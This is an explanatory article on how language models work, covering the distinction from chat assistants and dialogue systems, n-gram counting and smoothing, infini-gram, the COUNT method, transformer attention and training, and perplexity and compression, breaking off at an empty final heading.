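# What Pre-trained Language Models Compute and How They Differ from Dialogue Systems

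## What language models, chat assistants and dialogue systems are

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words or parts of words. For example, a good model gives "all" a high probability of coming next after "so long and thanks for", and "of" a low one. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini combines a language model with the further training, instructions and software that let people ask it questions. Dialogue systems are an older family of programs that hold a conversation with a person, often to complete one task, such as booking a flight. For most of their history, they did not use large language models.

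In everyday speech, people often use "language model", "chat assistant" and "dialogue system" interchangeably. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, accept that "language model" now also means an agent that converses and acts in the world. They then give its narrower technical meaning, a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. Much of the confusion about what these systems can do starts when people shift from the technical sense to the everyday one.

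### Tokens, context and the next-token distribution

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the preceding space attached, but longer or rarer words are split into several tokens. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "concisely" takes three. Text in other languages tends to be split into smaller pieces because English dominates the training text. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

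The context is all the tokens the model receives before the one it predicts. When a model generates text, its own earlier output is part of the context, just like text a person typed. The simplest language models use a context of one or two tokens, and current large ones can use hundreds of thousands.

The model uses the context to compute a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities describe how text tends to continue rather than confidence that a claim is true, although the two can coincide when the text states a fact.

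A separate procedure turns the model's distributions into text. It picks a token, commonly at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If the procedure picks "all" in the example, the context becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The procedure repeats these steps until it reaches a length limit or picks a special token that marks the end.

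### The probability of a whole text

In *Sequence Modeling*, Mueller (2026) defines a language model as a system that produces probabilities over sequences of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin define it in terms of the next word only. The chain rule of probability makes the two definitions equivalent.

Take the text "the cat sat down" and suppose that each word is one token. The chain rule gives

P(the cat sat down) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat) × P(down | the cat sat)

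where the bar means "given". Each factor on the right is one entry from one next-token distribution, and the context grows by a token each time. With invented figures, suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as the opening token, "cat" 0.01 after "the", "sat" 0.08 after "the cat", and "down" 0.2 after "the cat sat". Then

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.000008

or eight in a million. Strictly, this is the probability that a text begins with these four tokens. For the probability that the text consists of them and nothing else, the end marker needs a factor too. If the model gives the marker 0.3 after "the cat sat down", the result is 2.4 in a million.

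For a text of any length the rule is

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

and it also runs backwards. Dividing the probability of "the cat sat down" by the probability of "the cat sat" recovers the 0.2 for "down". So anyone who has the probabilities of sequences has the next-token probabilities as well.

Any text of ordinary length has a tiny probability, and these probabilities are mostly useful for comparing texts. If "purple" had a probability of 0.00001 after "the cat sat", "the cat sat purple" would be 20,000 times less probable than "the cat sat down". A speech recogniser can use this ratio to choose between two transcriptions that sound similar.

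The chain rule is exact, but its factors are hard to estimate. Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, calls the full rule "not quite usable" for a model that relies on counting, because people use language creatively and no realistic amount of data covers it. Most long contexts have never occurred before. The main technical difference between the two kinds of language model described next, n-gram models and neural networks, is how they handle such contexts.

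### Four systems that people call "the AI"

| System | What goes in | What comes out | What its builders made it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | The last few tokens of a text | A next-token distribution, from counts | Scoring and predicting word sequences, notably in speech recognition |
| Base model | A long context, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | A next-token distribution, from a neural network | Predicting text of every kind |
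| Chat assistant | The user's message, plus instructions and the conversation so far | A finished reply, sometimes with actions such as a web search | Answering questions and following instructions |
| Task-built dialogue system | The user's latest words, plus a record of what the user wants | A question, an answer or an action such as a booking | Completing one kind of task |

An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of short token sequences in a body of text. A trigram model, which counts sequences of three, uses only the last two tokens of the context, so in the example above it would replace P(down | the cat sat) with P(down | cat sat). The output is fluent over a few words but incoherent over longer stretches. Jurafsky and Martin open their chapter on n-gram models with a sentence generated by a trigram model of Jane Austen, which begins "'You are uniformly charming!' cried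 he, with a smile of associating".

A base model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training, but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Like the n-gram model, it outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, but it can use the whole of a long context and produce sensible distributions for contexts that never appeared in its training text. Pre-training does not aim to make the model helpful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a base model "won't act quite like ChatGPT" and will not reliably follow instructions.

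A chat assistant is a product built around such a network. Its developers have trained the network further on example answers, human preferences and checkable problems, and have added software that prepares each context and handles the output. The user sees only part of what the model receives. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the context is 29 tokens long, and the user typed eight of them. The rest is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the operator places before the user's words, and markers that show who is speaking. The software may also let the model call other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model still only produces next-token distributions, so to run a search it generates the text of a search command, which the software then carries out.

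A task-built dialogue system is designed around a particular task. In the classic design, the program fills slots in a form, such as origin, destination and date, and keeps a running record of the user's goal, called the dialogue state. The simplest commercial versions, as Jurafsky and Martin describe them, asked prepared questions until the slots were full, queried a database and reported the results in template sentences. More recent ones may use a pre-trained network to identify "San Francisco" as the destination in what the user said, so these systems can also contain a language model of some kind. The network labels the words, and the surrounding program determines the next step.

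People often think chat assistants work more like older dialogue systems. In a survey reported in *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), 28% of respondents said that AI responds to a prompt by "guessing what words should come next". 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction. Early flight-booking systems did run on roughly a database and prewritten responses. The survey probably overstates the error slightly, because an assistant with a search tool does look some things up, and someone who has seen this could choose the database option in good faith. But even then, the model generates the reply by predicting one token at a time.

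### "What is the capital of France?"

One question, put to each system in turn, makes the differences concrete.

An n-gram model would continue with whatever usually followed the last few tokens in its corpus. A trigram model predicts from only the last two tokens, "France" and "?", so the word "capital" has no effect. The likely continuations are a closing quotation mark or the first word of a new sentence. Rephrasing the question as "The capital of France is" hardly helps, because the model then predicts from "France is", which in ordinary text is followed by "a" or "the" more often than by "Paris". A model that counted much longer sequences could answer correctly if its corpus contained the exact question followed by "Paris".

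A base model would continue the text, and "Paris" is one good continuation among several. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) uses this question to illustrate next-token prediction, with "Paris" as the next token. But other documents that contain the question continue differently. In *Beginner question*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user describes asking Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model from Meta, for the capital of Germany, thinking that it "should know the capital". The model produced a multiple-choice quiz with the options Columbus, Atlanta, New York and Denver, and gave A as the answer. After the user changed the set-up on another member's advice, the model produced a second quiz, which included Frankfurt but not Berlin.

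The model might have produced "Berlin" in a different context, but we can't tell from the thread. The user expected an assistant but had downloaded a text predictor, and a quiz is a reasonable continuation of a line that often appears at the start of one. The quiz had no correct option, probably in part because the model is small. It has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, while the largest models have trillions.

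A chat assistant would answer "Paris", or "The capital of France is Paris", and stop. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of the context the model might receive, an instruction to be a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and to answer concisely and correctly is followed by a marker for the user's turn and then the question. In that context, and after training on many thousands of questions paired with answers, a direct reply is far more probable than a quiz. The model also learns to stop by giving a high probability to an end-of-response token once the answer is complete.

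A task-built system for booking flights would reject the question because its form has no slot for a country's capital. It might reply "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that", Jurafsky and Martin's example of a rejection. The designers could have made it handle geography by adding a question type and a table of capitals, and its answer about France would then be correct as long as the table was correct.

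### How the names came to blur

Language models and dialogue systems began as separate projects. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described generating text by sampling from a statistical model of English in 1948, and in 1951 he measured how predictable English is by having people guess a passage letter by letter. In the 1970s and 1980s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM developed n-gram models for speech recognition and, according to Jurafsky and Martin, invented the term "language model". Early dialogue systems included ELIZA, a pattern-matching imitation of a psychotherapist from 1966, and GUS, a travel planner from 1977 whose slot-filling design dominated the industry for more than thirty years and reached phones with Apple's Siri. The two lines of work met around 2019, when researchers found that they could get a language model to do a task by typing a question and letting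 it predict the answer. OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, followed in 2020. On 30 November 2022, the company released a post-trained model from the GPT-3.5 series with a chat interface, and its announcement used one name for both the model and the product: "We've trained a model called ChatGPT which interacts in a conversational way" (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI also listed the assistant's faults, including that it kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. Press coverage blurred the distinctions further. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* has GPT-3 in the headline and GPT-3.5 in the text. History.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) counts Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant among ChatGPT's predecessors, which is true of ChatGPT as a conversational product, but the model inside it descends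 from Shannon's and Jelinek's work on prediction.

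## How n-gram models predict words by counting

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model turns counts of these sequences into next-token probabilities with one formula:

P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ≈ C(wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ) / C(wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus, the body of text that supplies the counts. The bottom line counts the last n − 1 tokens of the context wherever they appear, and the top line counts only the cases where the token in question came next.

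The formula ignores everything in the context before those n − 1 tokens, a simplification called the Markov assumption. Andrey Markov published the underlying mathematics in 1913, according to the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). He classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and worked out how likely a vowel was given the previous one or two letters.

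### A corpus of 17 words

Our example corpus is "the cat sat on the mat, the dog sat on the rug, the cat saw the dog". We treat each word as a token, ignore the commas and count each of the three clauses separately.

"The" occurs six times. "Cat" and "dog" each follow it twice, and "mat" and "rug" each follow it once. A bigram model (n = 2), which uses one token of context, therefore gives P(cat | the) = 2/6, or about 0.33. "Mat" gets 1/6, and "sat" gets zero because it never follows "the".

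A trigram model also distinguishes "on the" from "saw the". "On the" occurs twice, followed once by "mat" and once by "rug", so each gets a probability of 1/2. "Saw the" occurs once, followed by "dog", so the model gives "dog" a probability of 1 and "cat" a probability of 0.

But "saw the cat" is a sensible phrase that this corpus happens not to contain. The nonsensical "saw the on" also has a count of zero, so the trigram counts don't distinguish the two. Because the chain rule multiplies the probabilities of the words, the zero for "saw the cat" also makes the probability of "the cat saw the cat" zero, however ordinary the rest of it is.

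### Why most counts are zero

This problem, called sparsity, also occurs in real corpora. Jurafsky and Martin show bigram counts from 9,332 sentences by users of the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a 1990s dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants. Although they picked eight words that go well together, including "want", "eat", "chinese" and "food", 32 of the 64 possible pairs never occur.

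A larger n makes sparsity worse because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially while the corpus stays the same size. The toy corpus has eight different words, which allow 64 pairs, 512 triples and 4,096 four-word sequences. It contains only ten of the pairs, ten of the triples and eight of the four-word sequences. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million pairs and 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences. Even if every pair in Shakespeare were different, the works would contain only about 0.1% of the possible pairs.

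Longer n-grams produce more fluent text, but partly by copying. When Jurafsky and Martin sampled sentences from models of Shakespeare, the bigram output was coherent for a few words at a time, and the trigram output started to sound like Shakespeare. The 4-gram model produced "It cannot be but so", which comes directly from *King John*. Only six different tokens follow "It cannot be" in the corpus, so the model had few options for the next word.

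Even a web-sized corpus can lack ordinary sentences. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes, Hanada (2026) describes searching Google in December 2023 for "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary" and finding no exact match, although the sentence is true of tens of thousands of people. Hanada concludes that 4 or 5 is realistically the largest usable n.

With n that small, the model's context leaves out words that matter. Hanada's example is "London is the biggest city in". A trigram model uses only "city in", so it may well continue with "India". A 7-gram model would still have "London" in its context, but for "London, with nearly nine million people, is the biggest city in", n would have to be 12. For any fixed n, an important word can fall outside the context, and raising n to include it leaves fewer matching passages to count.

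### Backing off, discounting and "stupid backoff"

The usual remedies combine long contexts with short ones. Backoff is the simplest to describe. If the corpus has no example of "saw the cat", the model drops the earliest token of the context and estimates the probability from how often "cat" follows "the". This gives 2/6, a reasonable guess, while "on" still gets a probability of zero at this step because it never follows "the".

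However, the model can't add 2/6 for "cat" to a distribution that already gives "dog" a probability of 1. It first has to reduce the probabilities of sequences it has seen, which is called discounting. Suppose it subtracts 0.5 from the count of 1 for "saw the dog", which lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.5. The model divides the other 0.5 among the other words that follow "the", in proportion to their counts, so "cat" gets 0.25 and "mat" and "rug" get 0.125 each. A full version also discounts the counts after "the", which leaves some probability for words that never follow it, such as "sat".

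Smoothing methods move probability from seen sequences to unseen ones. The crudest, add-one smoothing, adds one to every count, including the zeros, and moves far too much probability. In the restaurant corpus, it cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26 because it spreads probability over more than a thousand words that rarely follow "want". Interpolation instead takes a weighted average of the trigram, bigram and single-word estimates, with weights tuned on separate text. Around 2000, a more elaborate method, modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, became the standard baseline.

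*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants et al., 2007) introduced "stupid backoff", which scores words without producing a proper probability distribution. The paper used it for models built from up to 2 trillion tokens, with as many as 300 billion n-grams. If the full sequence occurs in the corpus, its score is its count divided by the count of the context. If it doesn't, the method shortens the context by one token and multiplies the resulting score by a fixed number; 0.4 worked well. It repeats this until it finds a match or reaches the frequency of the word on its own. The method doesn't use discounting, so it needs only the raw counts.

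In the toy corpus, "cat" after "saw the" scores 0.4 × 2/6, or about 0.13. "Sat" requires two steps back and scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/17, or about 0.02. The table compares the methods for the context "saw the", using weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for interpolation.

| Method | "dog" | "cat" | "mat" | Sum over all eight words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trigram counts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Add-one smoothing | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
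| Interpolation | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Backoff with a discount of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Stupid backoff | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.37 |

The stupid backoff scores add up to 1.37, so they are not probabilities. They still work for a translation program that only has to rank candidate sentences, but not for uses that need a true next-token distribution.

### Infini-gram, an n-gram model with no fixed n

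In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) asked how well counting would work with as much text as modern neural models are trained on and no limit on n. The usual table of every n-gram and its count would be too large. They estimate that a table of 5-grams alone would take up 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Their system instead uses a suffix array to count sequences on request.

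A suffix array is an alphabetical index of every position in a text. To build one for the toy corpus, number the words from 1 to 17 and imagine 17 strips of text, each starting at a different word and running to the end of its clause. Sort the strips alphabetically and write down their starting positions. The last six entries are the strips that begin with "the":

| Starting position | Text from that position |
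|---|---|
| 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 13 | the cat saw the dog |
| 16 | the dog |
| 7 | the dog sat on the rug |
| 5 | the mat |
| 11 | the rug |

This order puts all occurrences of a sequence next to each other. To count "the cat", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it. These entries are for positions 1 and 13 in the text, and they are adjacent in the list, so the count is two. The block for "the" has six entries, so the probability of "cat" after "the" is again 2/6. The program finds each end of a block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. The length of the sequence hardly affects how long the search takes.

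Liu and colleagues built the index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processors, and it took up about 10 terabytes of disk. Counting an n-gram took under 20 milliseconds on average. They indexed 5 trillion tokens in all, which made theirs the largest n-gram model anyone had built at that point.

Infini-gram predicts a token from the longest suffix of the context that occurs in the corpus, where a suffix is an unbroken run of tokens ending at the context's last token. If the context is "the dog saw the", neither the whole context nor "dog saw the" occurs in the toy corpus, but "saw the" occurs once, so the model predicts the token that follows it there. Liu and colleagues call the length of the match plus one the effective n, which is 3 here.

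Unlike ordinary backoff, infini-gram shortens the context only if the context is missing from the training data, not if the next token has never followed it there. The probabilities therefore sum to one without discounting, but some tokens still get a probability of zero. After "the dog saw the", infini-gram would give "dog" a probability of 1 and "cat" a probability of 0.

Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on documents from the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text. They built its counts from 360 billion tokens of the Pile's training portion, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test documents. They treated a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. Infini-gram predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same data. The median effective n was 7, so the longest usable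 match was typically six tokens of context. When the effective n was 16 or more, accuracy rose above 75%.

For more than half the tokens, the matched context had only one continuation in the corpus, like "saw the" in the toy corpus. That continuation was right 75% of the time, although the model gave it a probability of 1. Predictions based on a single continuation are therefore more reliable than the toy example suggests, but their probabilities are too high.

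The model did well at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in", and names that had already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was poor at recalling facts, for instance when predicting the first token of a name. Once a name has begun, the last few tokens are usually enough to predict the rest, but choosing the right name often depends on earlier text.

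Counts from infini-gram also improved neural models of the time. Liu and colleagues averaged its probabilities with those of Llama-2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. On the Pile's test documents, perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which 1 is perfect, fell from 4.65 to 3.95. The smaller Llama-2 13B did better with the counts than the 70B model did without them. The combination was much less useful for writing text. In early experiments, infini-gram sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which disrupted the text that followed. Liu and colleagues concluded that the combined model was not ready to replace neural models.

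### New wording defeats a longer match

An unlimited n does not help when a context's wording is new. Suppose the toy model has to continue "the kitten". The word "kitten" is not in the corpus, so no suffix of the context matches, and the model uses overall word frequencies instead. The most frequent word is "the", with 6 of the 17 tokens, so the model predicts "the" and produces "the kitten the".

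A person would continue "the kitten" with "sat", guessing that a kitten does the sorts of things a cat does. An n-gram model can't use "the cat sat" in its corpus to make this prediction, because "kitten" and "cat" are separate entries in its index, no more alike than "kitten" and "on". Jurafsky and Martin point out that n-gram models cannot generalise from training text to new text unless the words are identical.

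A larger corpus would include "kitten", and eventually "the kitten sat". But Infini-gram can use a long context only if the corpus contains it word for word, so a single unfamiliar word anywhere in the context still ends the match. In the longer sentence about London, a match that reached back to the city's name would have to include "with nearly nine million people". If the corpus has the fact only in another phrasing, Infini-gram can't use "London" in its prediction, just as a trigram model can't. Neural language models avoid this by representing words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways, so what the network learns about "cat" also applies to "kitten".

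### What n-gram counts are used for now

Neural models have largely replaced n-gram models for prediction, but researchers still use n-gram counts, for example to search training data. Liu and colleagues put their infini-gram engine online, where anyone can count a phrase in several public corpora. The engine can also retrieve the documents that contain the phrase. Researchers also treat overlapping n-grams as a standard sign that test questions have leaked into training data. Others use n-gram tables to measure how closely a neural model's predictions follow simple counts.

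N-gram models are also simple enough to analyze mathematically. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, used them to study what happens when models learn from text that earlier models generated. If a word makes up a share p of the text and a model generates M tokens, the word has a (1 − p)ᴹ chance of being absent from the new text. In one experiment, Riis fitted a trigram model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and generated 120,000 tokens per round. At that size, a word with a frequency of one in 100,000 has about a 30% chance of disappearing in a single round. Rare phrases disappear too, and the model then backs off to shorter contexts, which keeps the text fluent but makes it more generic. Riis does not claim that neural models behave exactly like this.

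The most direct use in a current language model is COUNT, which Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, introduced in October 2026. It gives a neural model the n-gram counts as an extra input. A neural model normally starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. COUNT looks up which tokens most often followed the last one to six tokens in the training corpus, and scores them with stupid backoff. It then combines the vectors that the model already uses for those likely next tokens, weighted by their scores, and adds the result to the current token's own vector:

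input = e + (1/J) Σⱼ Σₖ S(wₖ | hⱼ) B[wₖ]

Here e is the current token's vector, and h₁ to h_J are stretches of recent context. The main experiments use six. S(wₖ | hⱼ) is the stupid backoff score of a likely next token, and B[wₖ] is that token's vector. After "saw the" in the toy corpus, the addition would be mostly the vector for "dog", with some of the vector for "cat" because "cat" is common after "the".

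The scores do not have to sum to one, because the network uses them as an input rather than as a prediction. It can learn when to rely on them. Infini-gram instead averaged two sets of predictions, so bad counts directly affected the output. Magnusson and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that COUNT gave larger gains on general text.

The models had 60 million to 1 billion parameters. A standard model needed 46% to 89% more training computation to predict the next token as well as a model with COUNT (57% more at the billion-parameter size). To match it on 74 tasks in areas such as mathematics, code and general knowledge, measured by how well the model predicted the correct answers, a standard model needed 6% to 56% more. The largest table took up 797 gigabytes, but it was stored in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on the specialised chips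 that run the network. Training with COUNT ran at 93% to 98% of normal speed.

The table is also easy to change. Magnusson and colleagues mixed in counts from mathematical, biomedical or legal text without retraining the network. Giving the specialist counts a weight of 25% improved prediction of correct answers in all three fields. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose on average in mathematics and law, but the biomedical results were mixed.

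These are substantial reductions for a technique that adds no learned parameters. However, the largest model in the study had only about a billion parameters, and larger networks may already have learned most of what the table provides. In the infini-gram experiments, adding counts generally helped larger models less than smaller ones in the same family, although it still improved the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

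## How a pre-trained transformer computes the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns the context into lists of numbers and calculates the next-token distribution from them, rather than looking up counts. Each such calculation is called a forward pass.

After the context "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too", adapted from an example by Jurafsky and Martin, the next token could be "tired" if "it" is the chicken, or "wide" if "it" is the road. If each word is one token, a transformer can use all ten tokens to predict the next one, while a trigram model would use only the last two, "was too".

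### From tokens to vectors

The network stores a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. Small models use a few hundred numbers per token, and large ones use thousands. These vectors form the rows of a table called the embedding matrix. The forward pass begins by copying the row for each token in the context.

The row for "the" is the same wherever "the" appears, so the network also needs information about word order. Otherwise "the dog saw the cat" and "the cat saw the dog" would give it the same collection of vectors. The simplest method stores a vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector. More complex methods represent the distance between two tokens, often inside the attention step described next.

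At this point, the vector for "it" contains nothing about chickens or roads.

### How attention uses earlier tokens

Attention updates the vector at each position with information from that position and earlier ones. It first multiplies each vector x by three matrices of learned numbers:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼW_K,  vⱼ = xⱼW_V

It then compares position i with each position j up to and including i, and takes a weighted average:

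αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)

aᵢ = (αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ) W_O

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵢ, xⱼ | The current vectors at positions i and j |
| qᵢ | The query, which represents position i when the network compares it with other positions |
| kⱼ | The key, which represents position j in that comparison |
| vⱼ | The value, which is what position j contributes to the average |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | Learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values |
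| qᵢ · kⱼ | The dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results |
| dₖ | How many numbers a query or key contains |
| αᵢⱼ | The weight that position i gives to position j |
| W_O | A learned matrix that returns the result to the length of x |
| aᵢ | The output of attention at position i |

Softmax turns any list of scores s₁ … sₙ into positive numbers that sum to one:

softmax(s)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

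where exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from becoming so large that training breaks down.

Suppose queries and keys have four numbers each, and the query for "it" has a dot product of 4 with the key for "chicken", 4 with the key for "road" and 0 with its own key. If we ignore the other tokens, dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The output for "it" is therefore mostly an even mixture of the values for "chicken" and "road". This is reasonable, because the text up to "it" doesn't show which one the word refers to.

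Attention never uses later positions. In practice, the network calculates the scores for all pairs of positions at once, then sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. This step is the causal mask. Without it, the network could predict each token in its training text simply by copying it. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with M as the mask, the calculation up to the final multiplication by W_O is

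softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + M) V

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped.

Each layer runs several sets of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer used vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, and each head's queries, keys and values had 64 numbers each. Each head has its own learned matrices, so one could connect pronouns to nouns while another connects "are" to "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are".

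Attention requires a lot of computation in long contexts because it compares so many pairs of tokens. Each head in each layer makes 55 comparisons for ten tokens and about five billion for 100,000.

### Feed-forward layers and the residual stream

After attention, a feed-forward layer processes the vector at each position separately:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned vectors, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the original transformer, W₁ expands 512 numbers to 2,048, and W₂ reduces those back to 512. These two matrices contain about two-thirds of the learned numbers in each of the network's repeated units, called blocks.

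Attention and the feed-forward layer both add their outputs to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In the usual modern arrangement, one block computes

t = x + Attention(LayerNorm(x))

h = t + FFN(LayerNorm(t))

LayerNorm rescales a vector so that its entries have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned scale and shift. The block's output h becomes the input x to the next block. Jurafsky and Martin describe models with 12 to 96 or more blocks.

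The running total at each position is called the residual stream. In the lower blocks, it mainly represents the current token, and by the top it usually represents the next one. Only attention moves information between positions. In the example, the stream at the last position starts as the vector for "too". One block might add information about "chicken" and "road" to the stream at "it", and a later block might copy some of that information to the stream at "too".

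### From a final vector to probabilities

The network predicts the next token from h, the final vector at the last position. It calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of h with that token's output vector. Many models reuse the vectors in the embedding matrix as output vectors. Softmax then turns the logits into the next-token distribution.

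Suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens, vectors have two numbers, and h is (2, 1).

| Token | Output vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tired" | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| "wide" | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| "blue" | (1, −2) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, and dividing each one by this total gives the probabilities. The probabilities sum to 0.99 rather than 1 because of rounding.

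The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged, while adding 1 to a single logit makes its token about 2.7 times more probable relative to the others. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a transformer doesn't need the smoothing that n-gram models use. The forward pass ends with this probability distribution over the next token.

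The dot products also explain how learning about "the cat" carries over to "the kitten". Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that contexts with similar continuations tend to get similar final vectors. "Sat" therefore gets a similar logit after both phrases.

### How training sets the weights

All the learned numbers, or weights, start out random. Pre-training adjusts them to reduce a single quantity, the loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training program averages this over all positions:

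L = −(1/T) × [log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) + … + log P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ)], with t = T

where T is the number of predictions and log is the natural logarithm. In the example, the loss at the last position is 0.17 if the text continues with "tired", 2.17 if it continues with "wide" and 3.17 if it continues with "blue".

During training, the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Because of the causal mask, a single forward pass produces a valid next-token distribution at every position, and the program can score them all together. Each prediction uses the real preceding text as context, even where the model would have predicted something else. Generating new text is slower because the model can't predict a token until the one before it has been generated.

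To reduce the loss, the program calculates its gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the whole gradient in one pass backwards through the network. Using the entire corpus for every step would cost too much, so each step uses a small random batch of text.

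The gradient for a single logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. If the text continues with "wide", the gradients for "tired", "wide" and "blue" are 0.84, −0.89 and 0.04. If the program could change the logits directly, with η = 1, they would go from 3, 1 and 0 to 2.16, 1.89 and −0.04, and the probability of "wide" would rise from 0.11 to 0.41. In reality, the program changes the weights that produce the logits, in much smaller steps, and these weights also affect predictions in other contexts.

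### Log-perplexity, perplexity and compression

Researchers evaluate a model by calculating the same average on text that they kept out of training. This average is the log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × log P(text)

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

The earlier example gave "the cat sat down" a probability of 0.000008. Its negative natural logarithm is 11.74. Dividing by the number of tokens, four, gives a log-perplexity of 2.93 and a perplexity of 18.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens.

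A single bad prediction can greatly increase perplexity. If the text ended with "purple", which had a probability of 0.00001, instead of "down", which had a probability of 0.2, the perplexity would be 224. If the model assigns zero probability to any token that occurs, the perplexity is infinite.

The loss also measures how well a model could compress text. Arithmetic coding gives every possible text its own slice of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as the model's probability for that text, and stores the text as a binary number within that slice. More likely texts get wider slices, which need fewer digits. A text with probability P needs about −log₂ P bits, so "the cat sat down" needs about 17 bits, compared with 128 in ordinary computer storage. Anyone with the same model can recover the exact text from the number. The stored length is at most two bits more than the model's total loss, measured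 in bits, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that, conversely, any efficient compressor that preserves alphabetical order can be turned into an equally good next-token predictor. This is not true of compressors in general if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to undo. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist.

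The compression can be very good if the model's size isn't counted. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, to compress a megabyte of news published about a year after the model's release. The model needed 0.60 bits per byte of text, compared with 2.47 for the standard compression program zstd. But anyone who wants to decompress the file also needs the model. Even the smallest Qwen3 model Greene tested takes up 600 megabytes. Greene estimates that, counting the model's size, it would beat zstd only on about 2.9 gigabytes or more of similar text.

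### What the training objective rewards

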